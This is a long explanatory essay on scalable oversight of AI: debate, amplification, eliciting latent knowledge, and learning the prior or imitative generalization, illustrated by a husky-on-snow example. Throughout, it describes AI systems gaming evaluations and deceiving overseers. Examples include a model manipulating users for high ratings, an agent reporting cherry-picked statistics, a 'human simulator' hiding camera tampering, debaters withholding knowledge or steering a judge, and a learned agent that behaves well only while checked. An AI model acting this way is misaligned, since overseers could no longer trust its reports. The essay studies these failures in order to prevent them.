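# Transferring an AI model's knowledge to its overseer: learned priors, tutoring, and the line between teaching and manipulation

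## The knowledge gap between an AI system and its overseer

Human oversight of an AI system means using people's evaluations to train the system or to decide whether to accept what it produces. In the simplest case, people demonstrate the task, for instance by labelling images, and the system learns to copy them. Often people cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control its joints, but most can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Developers turn such comparisons into a reward and train the system to earn more of it. The overseer, or judge, is the person who makes these evaluations, alone or with AI help.

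An overseer must be able to recognise a good result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists tasks where no single person can do so, including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could wait to see how the economy fares, but learning from feedback that takes years is very slow. They therefore use a proxy, a short-term measure that usually goes along with what they want. If the proxy is user satisfaction, a system that maximises it may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

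A weak overseer can also approve bad work in which every statement is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science study. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, then pick the most surprising one and report it as the finding. The reported numbers would be correct, and an overseer who read only the write-up would have little reason to reject it.

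### Computational gaps and knowledge gaps

There is a computational gap when an overseer has all the relevant knowledge but can't carry out all the reasoning steps. Suppose an AI system writes a proof thousands of pages long, and the judge is a mathematician who knows every definition in it. The mathematician can check any given line, but checking all of them would take years. Irving and colleagues discuss a proof of this length, but their judge also doesn't know the mathematics. Their example therefore combines a computational gap with a lack of knowledge, and the two are better treated separately.

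A knowledge gap exists when the model has learned facts, concepts or intuitions from data that the overseer lacks. Suppose a system proposes an amino-acid sequence for a new protein and predicts that it will fold into a shape that blocks a virus. The prediction rests on regularities across many known proteins, which no biologist has learned. Extra time would not help the biologist much, because going through the network's arithmetic line by line would only confirm that the network makes this prediction. Barnes (2021) also uses protein folding as a hard case in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Barnes argues that pictures could help people follow instructions for recognising dog breeds, because people are well adapted to vision, but that it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold. A laboratory could make the protein and test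 it. Such experiments can close some knowledge gaps, but they cost money and help little when a decision cannot wait for the result.

Oversight research has mostly modelled the computational gap between an AI system and its overseer. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong emphasis. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a (quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate any computer that physics permits. If the conjecture holds, even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Yet AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seems to solve an NP-hard problem. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to AlphaFold having learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

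The argument concerns what is likely, and it does not rule out ordinary computational gaps. A model can read a million lines of code overnight without violating any conjecture, and its human reviewer cannot keep up. But the argument suggests that a theory of oversight that covers only computation omits a large part of the problem.

### Amplification and debate

Two proposals from 2018 let an overseer judge a hard question without first learning most of what the AI knows. One, amplification, extends a human's judgement by splitting a question into parts that AI assistants answer. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person writes a subquestion, gets an answer from a copy of the current model, repeats this a few times and then composes a final answer. Developers train the model to predict these final answers. At first the model's replies are noise, so the person works alone. The model then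 learns to copy the simple answers, which makes the person's next answers slightly better, and the cycle continues. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask what each would cost, whom it would serve and how it might fail, and could split each of those questions again. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone.

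Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the person's place. In one of them, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many applications of the same reshuffling rule. The program could look up the correct result of any single application, so the model had access to every fact it needed and only had to learn to chain the facts together. The gap was therefore purely computational. On all five tasks, models trained with the method learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

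In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number and names the winner. For a number of *n* binary digits, this takes about *n* rounds, although the range contains 2ⁿ numbers, and the judge learns almost nothing about how primes are distributed.

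Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before a judge who may question it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees does no better than chance. The judges may be people or weaker AI models, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers both.

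Irving and colleagues had no AI systems that were generally better than people at reasoning, so they tested debate with debaters who knew more than the judge. The debaters saw a picture that the judge could not see, and could reveal a few of its pixels. This knowledge gap is mild because the judge lacks a fact that the debater can simply show, and the rules make it impossible to forge. It is much harder to show a judge a regularity spread over thousands of proteins.

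A judge can also sometimes assess an argument that uses unfamiliar concepts. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who understands none of these words can still see that the free functor must be unique. This works because mathematicians have made the rules for using the words explicit. Irving and colleagues concede that people routinely reason with concepts that nobody can formalise, and that a debater might be unable to convince a judge that an unfamiliar way of reasoning is sound. Researchers disagree about whether a judge could learn any such concept given enough time.

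### What the formal guarantees cover

The guarantees for debate come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system gives it solutions to check, it can solve those in NP. If it judges a debate between two optimal players over a polynomial number of turns, it can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras,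 2023) reduced this to a polynomial number, even when the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. Both results are stated in terms of computation steps.

Li and colleagues' protocol is more recent and more realistic, since it allows for arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob picks one of the papers she counts as support at random, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error overturns her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument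 is too fragile. Otherwise, the next round is about the paper he picked, and the rounds continue until they reach a claim that the human judge settles directly.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better as long as the theory treats human judgement as a black box that takes in a question and returns a verdict. They note that all earlier debate theory treats it this way. But a biologist judging a debate about a protein may have no view, or a mistaken one, on the last claim to be settled, such as whether one stretch of the chain will stay rigid when it lies next to another. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases in which the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes after *k* wrong verdicts. In standard online learning, where the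 learner sees the labels, *k* wrong labels lead to roughly *k* extra mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

A paper of March 2026 addresses the omission of knowledge directly. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, observes that existing theory treats debaters as “abstract computational agents” and does not formalise differences in what they know. Young represents each possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each model covers some of the directions in this space, depending on its training data, and one further direction stands for what the judge values. Let K be the best score that the stronger model reaches alone, and let η measure how much of the valued direction only the other model covers. The gain from debate is then

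Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

The gain is about η²/2K when η is small compared with K, which hardly justifies a debate, and close to η itself when η is large. For example, suppose one model covers directions 1 and 2, the other covers directions 1 and 3, and the judge values 2 and 3 equally. Each model alone scores 0.71 and together they score 1, a gain of 0.29. Two copies of one model have η = 0 and gain nothing over a single model that grades its own answers against written principles. Irving and colleagues had recommended using the same network for both sides, to keep them equally strong. Young also shows that both debaters hold back knowledge if the bonus for arguing one's own side exceeds what pooling that knowledge would add to the score.

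This result is limited in scope because Young models a difference in knowledge between the two debaters, not between the AI and its overseer. Young also assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, and lists this among the paper's limitations. With such a judge, a second copy of the model is bound to be useless, because its job in the original proposal is to expose flaws that the judge would have missed. The paper does give debate theory a first account of what the debaters know.

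Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is correct. There are usually many ways to win, so the debater can choose true claims, and ways of framing and ordering them, that have this effect. In their model, each round may leak very little information to the judge, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

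### Why a model may give human-like answers

Barnes explains why training a model to answer questions may not get it to report what it knows. Developers train the model on D, a set of labelled questions that humans can answer. They hope it will then truthfully answer D*, a different set that the overseer wants answered but humans cannot answer. At least two rules fit D: the model could report what its own information implies, or it could report what a human would say. Both rules give the same answers where the human labels are correct, so training on those questions does not favour the first. Where the labels contain human mistakes, the second rule fits better. On D*, the two rules can give different answers, and nobody can check which are right.

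*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model's internal picture of events may include the tampering. When asked whether the people are safe, the model could answer from that internal picture and report the problem, or it could predict what a person watching the footage would conclude and answer that all is well. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC calls the first approach "direct translation" and the second a "human simulator".

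Developers can widen the set of questions they train on. Barnes notes that reinforcement learning needs only people who can recognise a good answer, that debate and amplification need only people who can recognise a good explanation of one, and that experiments can settle some further questions. Barnes doubts that these methods together would cover everything a model may have learned from raw data. Developers also cannot yet count on training to generalise well to the remaining questions. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, including training on easy questions in the hope of getting good answers to hard ones. No technique did reliably well on the three difficulties they set.

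A large enough team of people and AI assistants might rediscover what the model knows by ordinary scientific work. ARC worries that this would take too many resources, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can build kinds of understanding that a humanly comprehensible inquiry cannot reach with similar computing resources. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) remarks that this lack of competitiveness is the only counterexample the 2021 report gives against debate and amplification. On that view, the overseer could in principle learn what the model knows, but too late for the knowledge to be useful.

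The alternative is to pass on to the overseer what the model has already learned. One way is to search for background material, such as a text or an annotated network, that teaches a human what they would have learned from the data. Christiano proposed this in 2020 as learning the prior, and Barnes's imitative generalization is a simplified form of it. In both, human judgements of plausibility guide the search. The other way is tutoring, in which the AI teaches the overseer who will then evaluate it, and so influences that evaluation.

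## How learning the prior and imitative generalization work

A prior assigns each hypothesis a plausibility before any data come in. A neural network's prior is implicit in the kinds of solution that its design and training procedure favour. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggests that training may end with the smallest weights that fit the data, or with whatever solution gradient descent finds most easily. Neither is closely related to what a person would believe after studying the same data. As a result, Christiano argues, networks need more data than they should and can generalise in ways that people would reject. He proposes that humans supply the prior instead.

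### Why a network's own prior may be unsafe

Christiano argued in 2020 that the prior matters for safety, partly because a poor prior can favour solutions that contain a better prior. This is not obvious, because if neural networks are the best technology available, careful and careless developers will both use them and accept the same prior.

His argument starts from universal priors, which theorists use as an idealised model of very flexible learners. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all possible data x. Given enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions. With limited data they can differ a great deal. Suppose the hypotheses are computer programs, and shorter programs count as more plausible. Suppose also that the programming language is wasteful, so that a programmer has to type every character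 ten times. A hypothesis that needs 1,000 characters in a sensible language now takes 10,000. But an interpreter for the sensible language might need only 200 characters, which come to 2,000 in the wasteful one. The interpreter and the hypothesis together then take 3,000 characters, so the most plausible explanation of the data goes through the interpreter. (The lengths are invented.)

Christiano thinks that a reasoning agent could serve as the interpreter. An agent with time to think can do better than treating all programs of the same length as equally likely. For example, it can rule out every hypothesis under which nobody would exist to ask the question. If a short program can specify such an agent, the most plausible explanation of the data may be that an agent is trying to predict it. Many goals would give an agent a reason to predict well during training, and some of them would also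 give it a reason to stop once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano considers this a large obstacle in theory but says its practical importance is unclear.

The prior also affects what a model does with questions that nobody can check. Christiano calls a fact accessible if overseers can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also outputs it. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next by tracking what she is thinking. Her next sentence is accessible, but her thoughts may not be, because the model would need extra machinery to turn its internal picture of them into words. It would be simpler to give the answer it predicts the overseer will rate most highly, as the "human simulator" in ARC's report does. *Notes on learning the prior*, a later reconstruction of the argument, traces the problem to the network's prior, since a training process that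 favours simple solutions may favour this one.

This also explains why careful developers would lose more than careless ones. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by measuring the effect on a few numbers. It would neglect whatever it could not measure, so its code would become unmaintainable and it would lose its customers' goodwill. People who want a good future need answers to many questions that are hard to settle by measurement, such as whether they control a resource or only appear to. An AI system with a simpler goal might need fewer of those answers or be able to use its inaccessible knowledge without putting it into words.

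The argument has several steps that nobody has demonstrated for real networks, most importantly the claim that the agent or the substitution would be the simpler solution. Less support is needed for the weaker claim that two solutions can fit the training data equally well, so that something other than the data determines which one results.

### From a human forecaster to background material

Christiano introduces his proposal with a forecasting problem. D is a set of questions about the last few years and their outcomes, and D\* is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D\*, so the network's prior determines how it generalizes from past to future.

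If both sets are small, no network is needed, because a person can read all of D, learn from it and then answer every question in D\*.

Now suppose D\* is too large for one person to answer, but D is still small enough to read. The person answers a random sample of D\*, and a network learns to predict those answers and supplies the rest. The person has applied the lessons of D to D\*, so the network only has to answer questions of the same kind as the ones it learned from.

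D may contain billions of examples, too many for anyone to read. Christiano proposes giving the person a text z, at first only a few pages long, to take as given when answering questions. It might contain a few methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about how the world works and estimates of many quantities. Someone, or a search procedure, has to find a text that captures what can be learned from D. The person can help judge candidate texts without reading D, because each judgement concerns either the text alone or the text and a single past question.

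### The objective

The search looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a question x and a correct answer y in D. The first term measures how plausible a person finds z before seeing the data. In the second, P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person gives to the correct answer after reading z and assuming that it is true. A text scores well if people find it believable and if it leads them to the right answers about the past.

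*Notes on learning the prior* derives this expression from Bayes' rule, P(z | D) = P(D | z)·P(z)/P(D). The denominator is the same for every z, so it does not affect which z is most probable. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum. The last step splits P(D | z) into one factor for each example, which is valid only if the examples are independent given z. Forecasts can violate this condition. If an unexpected war upset fifty forecasts at once, counting them as fifty separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate what they show, unless z accounts for the war.

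Although each judgement is small, there are too many for people to make. Searching through 10,000 candidate texts with a million examples in D would require ten billion judgements, so networks learn to imitate the people. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a version without amplification that uses three such networks.

| Quantity | Question for people | Network that imitates the answers |
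|---|---|---|
| log Prior(z) | How plausible is z? | Prior model |
| log P(y \| x, z), for examples in D | Assuming z, how plausible is y as an answer to x? | Likelihood model for D |
| log P(y \| x, z\*), for questions in D\* | Assuming z\*, how plausible is y as an answer to x? | Final model for D\* |

In Barnes's description, developers first collect human answers to the questions in the top two rows and train the prior model and the likelihood model on them. They then search for z\*, the text with the highest total score from these two models. As the search reaches new texts, they ask people about those texts and retrain both models on the answers. Finally, people read z\* and answer a sample of questions from D\*, and the final model learns to imitate them. Developers deploy only the final model. Barnes suggests that the three networks could share weights, since their tasks overlap so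 much.

None of these networks learns directly from the correct answers in D. Those answers are used only in the search, which takes into account how much probability an imitated human would give them. Developers do something similar when they search for a prompt wording that improves a language model's performance on a set of examples, though usually without the first term.

#### Comparisons in place of probabilities

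People cannot say whether the log-probability of a long text is −400 or −500, so Barnes has them compare two texts, or two answers, and say which is more plausible. A network then learns a score for each item so that the gap between two scores predicts how people will choose between them. Christiano also notes that the ratio Prior(z)/Prior(z′) is enough for the search. If people consider z twenty times as plausible as z′, then log Prior(z) exceeds log Prior(z′) by 3.0, and the search can use that gap even if neither value is known.

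The search has to weigh plausibility against fit, so it needs the size of the plausibility gap between two texts. Comparisons give only indirect evidence of that size. If every labeller finds one text slightly more plausible than another, they will all choose it, and the learned gap will be large. The human prior may then count for more than the labellers intended. Asking labellers how much more plausible they find their choice would help, if they can answer reliably.

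#### Whether z is one hypothesis or a spread of them

As written, the objective seems to pick the single most probable hypothesis, called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and discard others that are almost as probable. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim is instead to find the best distribution over hypotheses. In Christiano's version, z can express uncertainty, for instance by treating all values between 2 and 3 as equally likely for the number of people each patient infects at the start of an epidemic.

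On this reading, z is a distribution over hypotheses, and the first term of its score has to become the average log-likelihood of D under the hypotheses in z. The second term subtracts KL(z‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far z has moved from p, the prior distribution over hypotheses. The z with the highest score is exactly the Bayesian posterior. If two hypotheses start out equally plausible and the data are three times as likely under one of them, the best z gives that hypothesis a probability of 75% and the other 25%, whereas a MAP estimate would keep only the first. Barnes concludes that the procedure then gives the same result as an ideal reasoner who had updated on all of D.

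*Notes on learning the prior* finds the published descriptions ambiguous on this point and argues that every concrete version of the procedure seems to produce a MAP estimate. This matters because a guidebook that presents only the leading hypothesis would make its readers too confident on D\*, where the runner-up may be right.

### The husky on snow

Barnes's main example uses photographs of dogs. In D, every husky is on snow. In D\*, which is unlabelled, some of the huskies are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell one breed from another, and no book on the subject exists. Here z is a guidebook that tells them how to label the photographs.

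Two rules for identifying huskies fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other is that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Training a network directly on D doesn't particularly favor the first rule. People would find the second rule absurd, even if they had never seen a husky, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog, not the ground beneath it.

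The following invented figures show how the objective uses this expectation. Suppose D contains 1,000 photographs, and a labeller who follows either rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each photograph. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so each rule gets about −105 for its fit to D. Suppose people give the wolf-like description a log prior of −20 and the snow rule −30.

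| Rule | Log prior | Fit to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −20 | −105 | −125 |
| Lots of white in the lower half | −30 | −105 | −135 |

The wolf-like description wins by 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, and all of this advantage comes from the human prior. People then use the winning guidebook to label photographs from D\*, including huskies on grass, and the final model learns from their labels.

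The snow rule would win if it fitted D better by more than 10. Across 1,000 photographs, that is an improvement of just over 0.01 for each. Labellers who follow the snow rule could achieve this by giving the correct label a typical probability of 0.91 instead of 0.90. If D held only 90 photographs, the snow rule could not win even if they gave every correct label a probability of 1, because it would gain only about 9.5. If D held a million, an advantage too small for anyone to notice would be enough, because the human prior contributes a fixed amount while the contribution of the data grows with every example.

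Enough observations should ordinarily overturn an initial opinion, but this causes trouble when D contains systematic mistakes. Suppose somebody has mislabelled a few dachshunds on snow as huskies. A labeller following the wolf-like description gives that label a probability of 0.01, while one following the snow rule gives it 0.9. Each of these photographs therefore favours the snow rule by log 90, or 4.5. After two of them, the wolf-like description is still ahead by 1, but a third puts the snow rule ahead by 3.5. Such mistakes can also favour a model that predicts what people would say. A human prior makes that model less likely to be chosen, but enough consistent errors can still outweigh the prior.

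One reader of Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at judging the prior plausibility of even simple statements, and that this is the main reason science exists. Barnes answered that science mostly collects data, which affects the likelihood, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the many theories that fit the data. She added that if people, with AI help, came to think the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Her reply seems right for questions where people can use D to check which prior predicts better. But on the questions that motivate the proposal, D doesn't distinguish between the two rules, so people would have to decide which prior to trust on general grounds. This is easy in the husky case but would be much harder for a biologist choosing between two unfamiliar rules about proteins.

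Barnes points out that nobody would use this procedure for dogs in real life. An employer would give the labellers an existing guide to dog breeds, or let them look through D and make their own notes. The procedure is worth using only if the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. The example also assumes that networks can learn to imitate human judgements accurately from plenty of samples. With weaker networks, the labels on D\* would reflect both what people would have said and the networks' limitations.

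### Keeping the networks to familiar cases

Networks tend to be much more reliable on cases from the same source as their training cases than on others, so the procedure uses each network only on these IID cases. The final model learns from a random sample of D\* and then answers other questions from D\*. *Notes on learning the prior* describes this as splitting D\* in two, with people answering one part and the network the other. It is harder to keep inputs IID for the prior and likelihood models, because the search is designed to move to new texts. If people had judged only vague, sensible guidebooks, the prior model's score for a strange one would be unreliable, and the search would tend to find texts whose scores were too high. Developers therefore keep collecting human judgements during the search.

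A model trained only on D must not label D\*, even if its task was to imitate people. Christiano advises developers to train separate models for the two sets, or one model on both. Only people apply what was learned from D to D\*, and they do so by reading z.

A reader of Christiano's post asked whether the difficulty had only moved back one step, since the network that predicts the human answers has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many samples from D\* as they like, and that networks do well under those conditions. Developers can also check a doubtful label for a picture in D\* by showing the picture and the guidebook to a person. With the usual approach, the labellers could not tell whether the label was right.

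The protection applies to average performance. Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same source. If the model gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the N training questions without one, but about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the 10N questions that follow. Christiano agreed that developers would need another method for failures too rare to appear in training. He replied that such methods, for instance training on inputs chosen to provoke failures, depend on recognising a bad answer, which nobody could do without z. He also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a network give the wrong label. Learning the prior is meant to turn an unfamiliar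 problem into the ordinary one of making a network robust.

### Why people have to use z

A reader asked Barnes what was wrong with a simpler scheme, in which developers train one model to predict the future and explain its predictions, reward it when the predictions come true, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. She answered that nothing forces the explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In the husky example, the model could label pictures by looking for snow but explain its labels by citing pointed ears and thick fur. It would score well on both its predictions and its explanations, yet the explanations would give no warning that it was about to misclassify a husky on grass.

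In imitative generalization, the predictions come from a person who has read the guidebook z, or from a network that imitates such a person. If the guidebook describes ears and fur, the person will look at ears and fur, and the guidebook's score depends on how well this helps them label the pictures in D. A description that sounded convincing but didn't help would get a poor score. People later follow the same guidebook on D\*.

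This connection would break if the network that imitates the person could do well by storing facts about D in its own weights. Charlie Steiner raised this possibility in the comments on Christiano's post, noting that the network would probably have far more parameters than z. Christiano replied that training would not reward this, because the network is trained to match the person's answer rather than the truth. Suppose z leaves out beagles, so a person who has read it can only guess which dog is a beagle. A network that correctly identified every beagle would then be a bad imitation, and training would push it back towards guessing. The score on beagles can improve only if information about them is added to z.

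People can use z without understanding it. A guidebook could consist of a single instruction to run a certain large neural network and copy its output, a case Barnes raised in her interview with AXRP. People could follow that instruction perfectly, and it would fit D as well as the network does. But the network might do anything on D\*, which is the problem developers started with. Only the first term of the objective can exclude such a guidebook. For that to happen, people must judge "trust this network" to be less plausible than an account they can examine, by a wide enough margin to make up for any loss of accuracy.

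### Background material the size of a library

A few pages of text cannot hold everything a large network learns from data. Christiano says that forecasts made using such a short text would be human-level only in a restricted sense, since they would not match those of someone who had spent years practising on D. He therefore suggests that z could be a whole library of facts, rules of thumb and estimates. Nobody would read all of it, so people would rely on amplification or debate to find and interpret the parts they need.

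In the debate version, two AI systems argue about what to predict for a question x, assuming that everything in the library is true, and each can quote short passages from it. If the picture shows a large grey dog, one debater might quote the page on huskies and the other a page on a similar breed, and the judge compares the two passages with the picture. *Notes on learning the prior* compares this to a person who can consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. The answers would be better than any unaided person could give, but they would still come from human judgement.

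The library also makes up for a weakness of debate, which Barnes illustrated on AXRP with an example from physics. One debater claims that a certain kind of problem is easier to solve using conservation of energy, and the other prefers to add up the forces. Neither has an argument beyond having tried many problems and seen what worked. In an ordinary debate, they could settle the matter only by going back to the record of past problems, and they would have to do this again each time a similar claim came up. With imitative generalization, the search goes through the data once and stores the result in z, where the debaters can look up when each method works. A debate can then end either in a step of reasoning that the judge accepts or in a passage of z that records what the data showed.

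The same assistants could instead browse D directly as needed, without a library. In reply to such a suggestion, Barnes argued that a debate would then need branches as large as the whole training set, at arbitrary points, to answer everything that debate with a library can answer. She considers that an unrealistic amount of computation. The library's main advantage is therefore that it saves computation. But computation and safety are hard to separate here, since developers who lack the computation to check an answer must either do without it or hope that it is right.

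Judging a whole library is harder than using it, because a person needs only a few relevant pages to label one picture, but the prior term covers every page. Debate may help with this too, because one debater can point to the least believable passage and argue that it should lower the score. Barnes adds that people could judge whether a particular change makes the library more or less plausible, instead of rating the library outright. This would work well if the claims in the library were independent. If they interact, two pages could each look reasonable but together imply something absurd, and a judge who saw them one at a time would miss it. Barnes did not know how serious an obstacle this would be.

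A large library could also contain pages that are not needed for D but that affect answers on D\*. Errors could easily remain in these pages because the past data would not test them. Christiano replies that such pages make the library longer without improving its fit, so a system whose task is to assess the prior would have a reason to cite them as evidence that z is needlessly complicated. Every page would then be scrutinized during the search, at least if that system is good enough to find the unneeded ones.

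Christiano first proposed storing so large a text in another network that could produce any part of it on request. He preferred to arrange the contents as a tree, in which simpler descriptions stand for more complicated ones until a person can read the result. He later became less optimistic about this degree of compression and came to expect that z would have to resemble the network's own structure. Barnes said on AXRP that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work. The extension also requires more of debate and amplification than the original proposals did. They would have to lead people to reasonable judgements of how plausible a claim is before any evidence, and there are no known correct answers to check those judgements against.

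## Arguments about whether the knowledge can be written down and found

The background material z has to hold everything that a neural network could learn from D, in a form that people can understand and a search can find. Barnes considers choosing this form a core difficulty of the scheme. She and Christiano considered three candidates: plain text, a tree of descriptions that another model produces, and a neural network with annotations.

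### Plain text

A text is the easiest z to use, but finding a good one is harder. Labellers can read the guidebook, apply it to a photograph and, when developers ask about the prior, say how believable they find the guidebook. In ordinary training, gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in the network would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. Text has no gradient, because a word such as "fluffy" can't be changed by a slight amount. A search would have to change some words and score the result again. A guidebook of 1,000 words, with 20,000 words to choose from at each position, has about 20 million versions that differ from it by a single word, and most of them are nonsense.

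Christiano suggests letting people guide the search by writing candidate texts or proposing changes to the current best one. A network would learn to generate similar proposals. It would turn a short list of numbers into a text, so the search could adjust the numbers instead of the words. He hopes, and finds it plausible, that imitating people's proposals will be easy compared with the rest of the procedure, and that searching among them will be easier than searching among neural networks. But the search would then depend on what people think of proposing. If no biologist would suggest the regularity that predicts how a protein folds, a network that imitates biologists may never produce it.

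People may also be unable to put some knowledge into words. Barnes thinks it is probably much harder to teach someone to recognise dog breeds through written explanation than by showing examples. Labellers who check for features named in a text may do worse than labellers who recognise a breed without knowing how they do it. She suggests adding diagrams to the guidebook. Developers could go further and include labelled photographs, so that labellers pick up the skill by looking. But the labellers might then learn a bad rule, such as looking at the snow in the photographs, and nobody could judge how plausible the rule was because nobody would have written it down.

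Christiano argues that if debate or amplification works at all, text is in some sense universal, so relying on it rules nothing out in principle. But he worries that a text expressing complex beliefs might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network that uses it.

### A tree of descriptions

A second model could store a text trillions of words long by outputting the *i*th word when given the number *i*. Christiano doubted that a flat sequence of words would work and preferred a tree. The top of the tree is z itself, which is too complicated for anyone to read. The model relates z to slightly simpler descriptions, then relates those to simpler ones still, until it reaches descriptions that a person can read directly. It only has to unpack one step at a time. If each description unpacked into ten simpler ones, twelve steps would lead to a trillion readable pages, but a person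 could reach any one of them in twelve steps.

A person labelling a picture of a large grey dog would, with AI help, follow the tree of descriptions from dogs to northern breeds to huskies, down to a page they could read. To judge whether the tree is plausible, people would presumably assess the pages at the bottom, and AI assistants would help them combine these judgements into a verdict on the more complicated descriptions above. This works only if each step preserves what matters. If a step leaves out an important exception, someone who reads the pages below it has no way to notice. Some knowledge, such as a weak regularity spread over thousands of proteins, may have no simpler form.

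The search can't handle whole trees, so Christiano proposed that it look for a short code that the second model would unpack into a tree. No person could read the code, so the readable pages would exist only after the model had unpacked it. The proposal therefore depends on training the model to unpack codes into the kind of trees that people with AI help would have proposed. Christiano described this training as an open machine-learning problem in its own right.

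About a year later, Christiano had largely given up this approach. A reader had asked whether the scheme assumes that developers can compress D into a small core of insights, as the laws of physics compress records of planetary motion. He replied that the assumption seemed right. The weights of a network trained on D are already a compressed form of D, and z only has to compete with those weights. He therefore expected z to be about as large as the weights and to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that developers would get by training directly on D. His main reservation was that this seemed really hard and might only restate the original problem.

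He also set aside the limits on people's time. He would first ask whether a person with plenty of time could use a z as large as the weights, and he expected the case of a busy person to be straightforward after that. This assumes away most of the computational gap but leaves the knowledge gap. A person who read one weight per second would need over 3,000 years to get through 100 billion of them, and even then they would learn nothing about huskies from the list without some explanation of what the numbers do.

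### A network with annotations

Barnes's remaining candidate is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. In her example, according to the notes, neuron 327 indicates dog ears and the final neuron indicates a husky. Labellers assume that the notes are correct, run the network on a photograph and read off the result. They can also see which other parts are active, such as the circuits for a fluffy coat, pointed ears, a tail and paws, and use this to answer further questions about the picture.

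This form deals with some of the problems of text. The weights can be trained by gradient descent, and developers can start from a network already trained on D, which will contain many useful features. People also don't need to understand every part. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. A written guidebook would be extremely long, because it would have to take this person through each picture pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges. Circuits marked "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat" make the task manageable. Labelled circuits might also help a biologist, who is in much the same position with protein sequences, provided that the circuits correspond to something a biologist has a word for.

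But the notes may be wrong. A circuit that detects snow does just as well on D if it is labelled "husky detector", because every husky in D is on snow. Fit to the data can't be used to detect the false label, so the prior has to rule it out. Barnes hopes that people will compare the notes with the network's structure. If they saw that a high value in the snow detector was enough to activate the husky detector, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would reject this as implausible.

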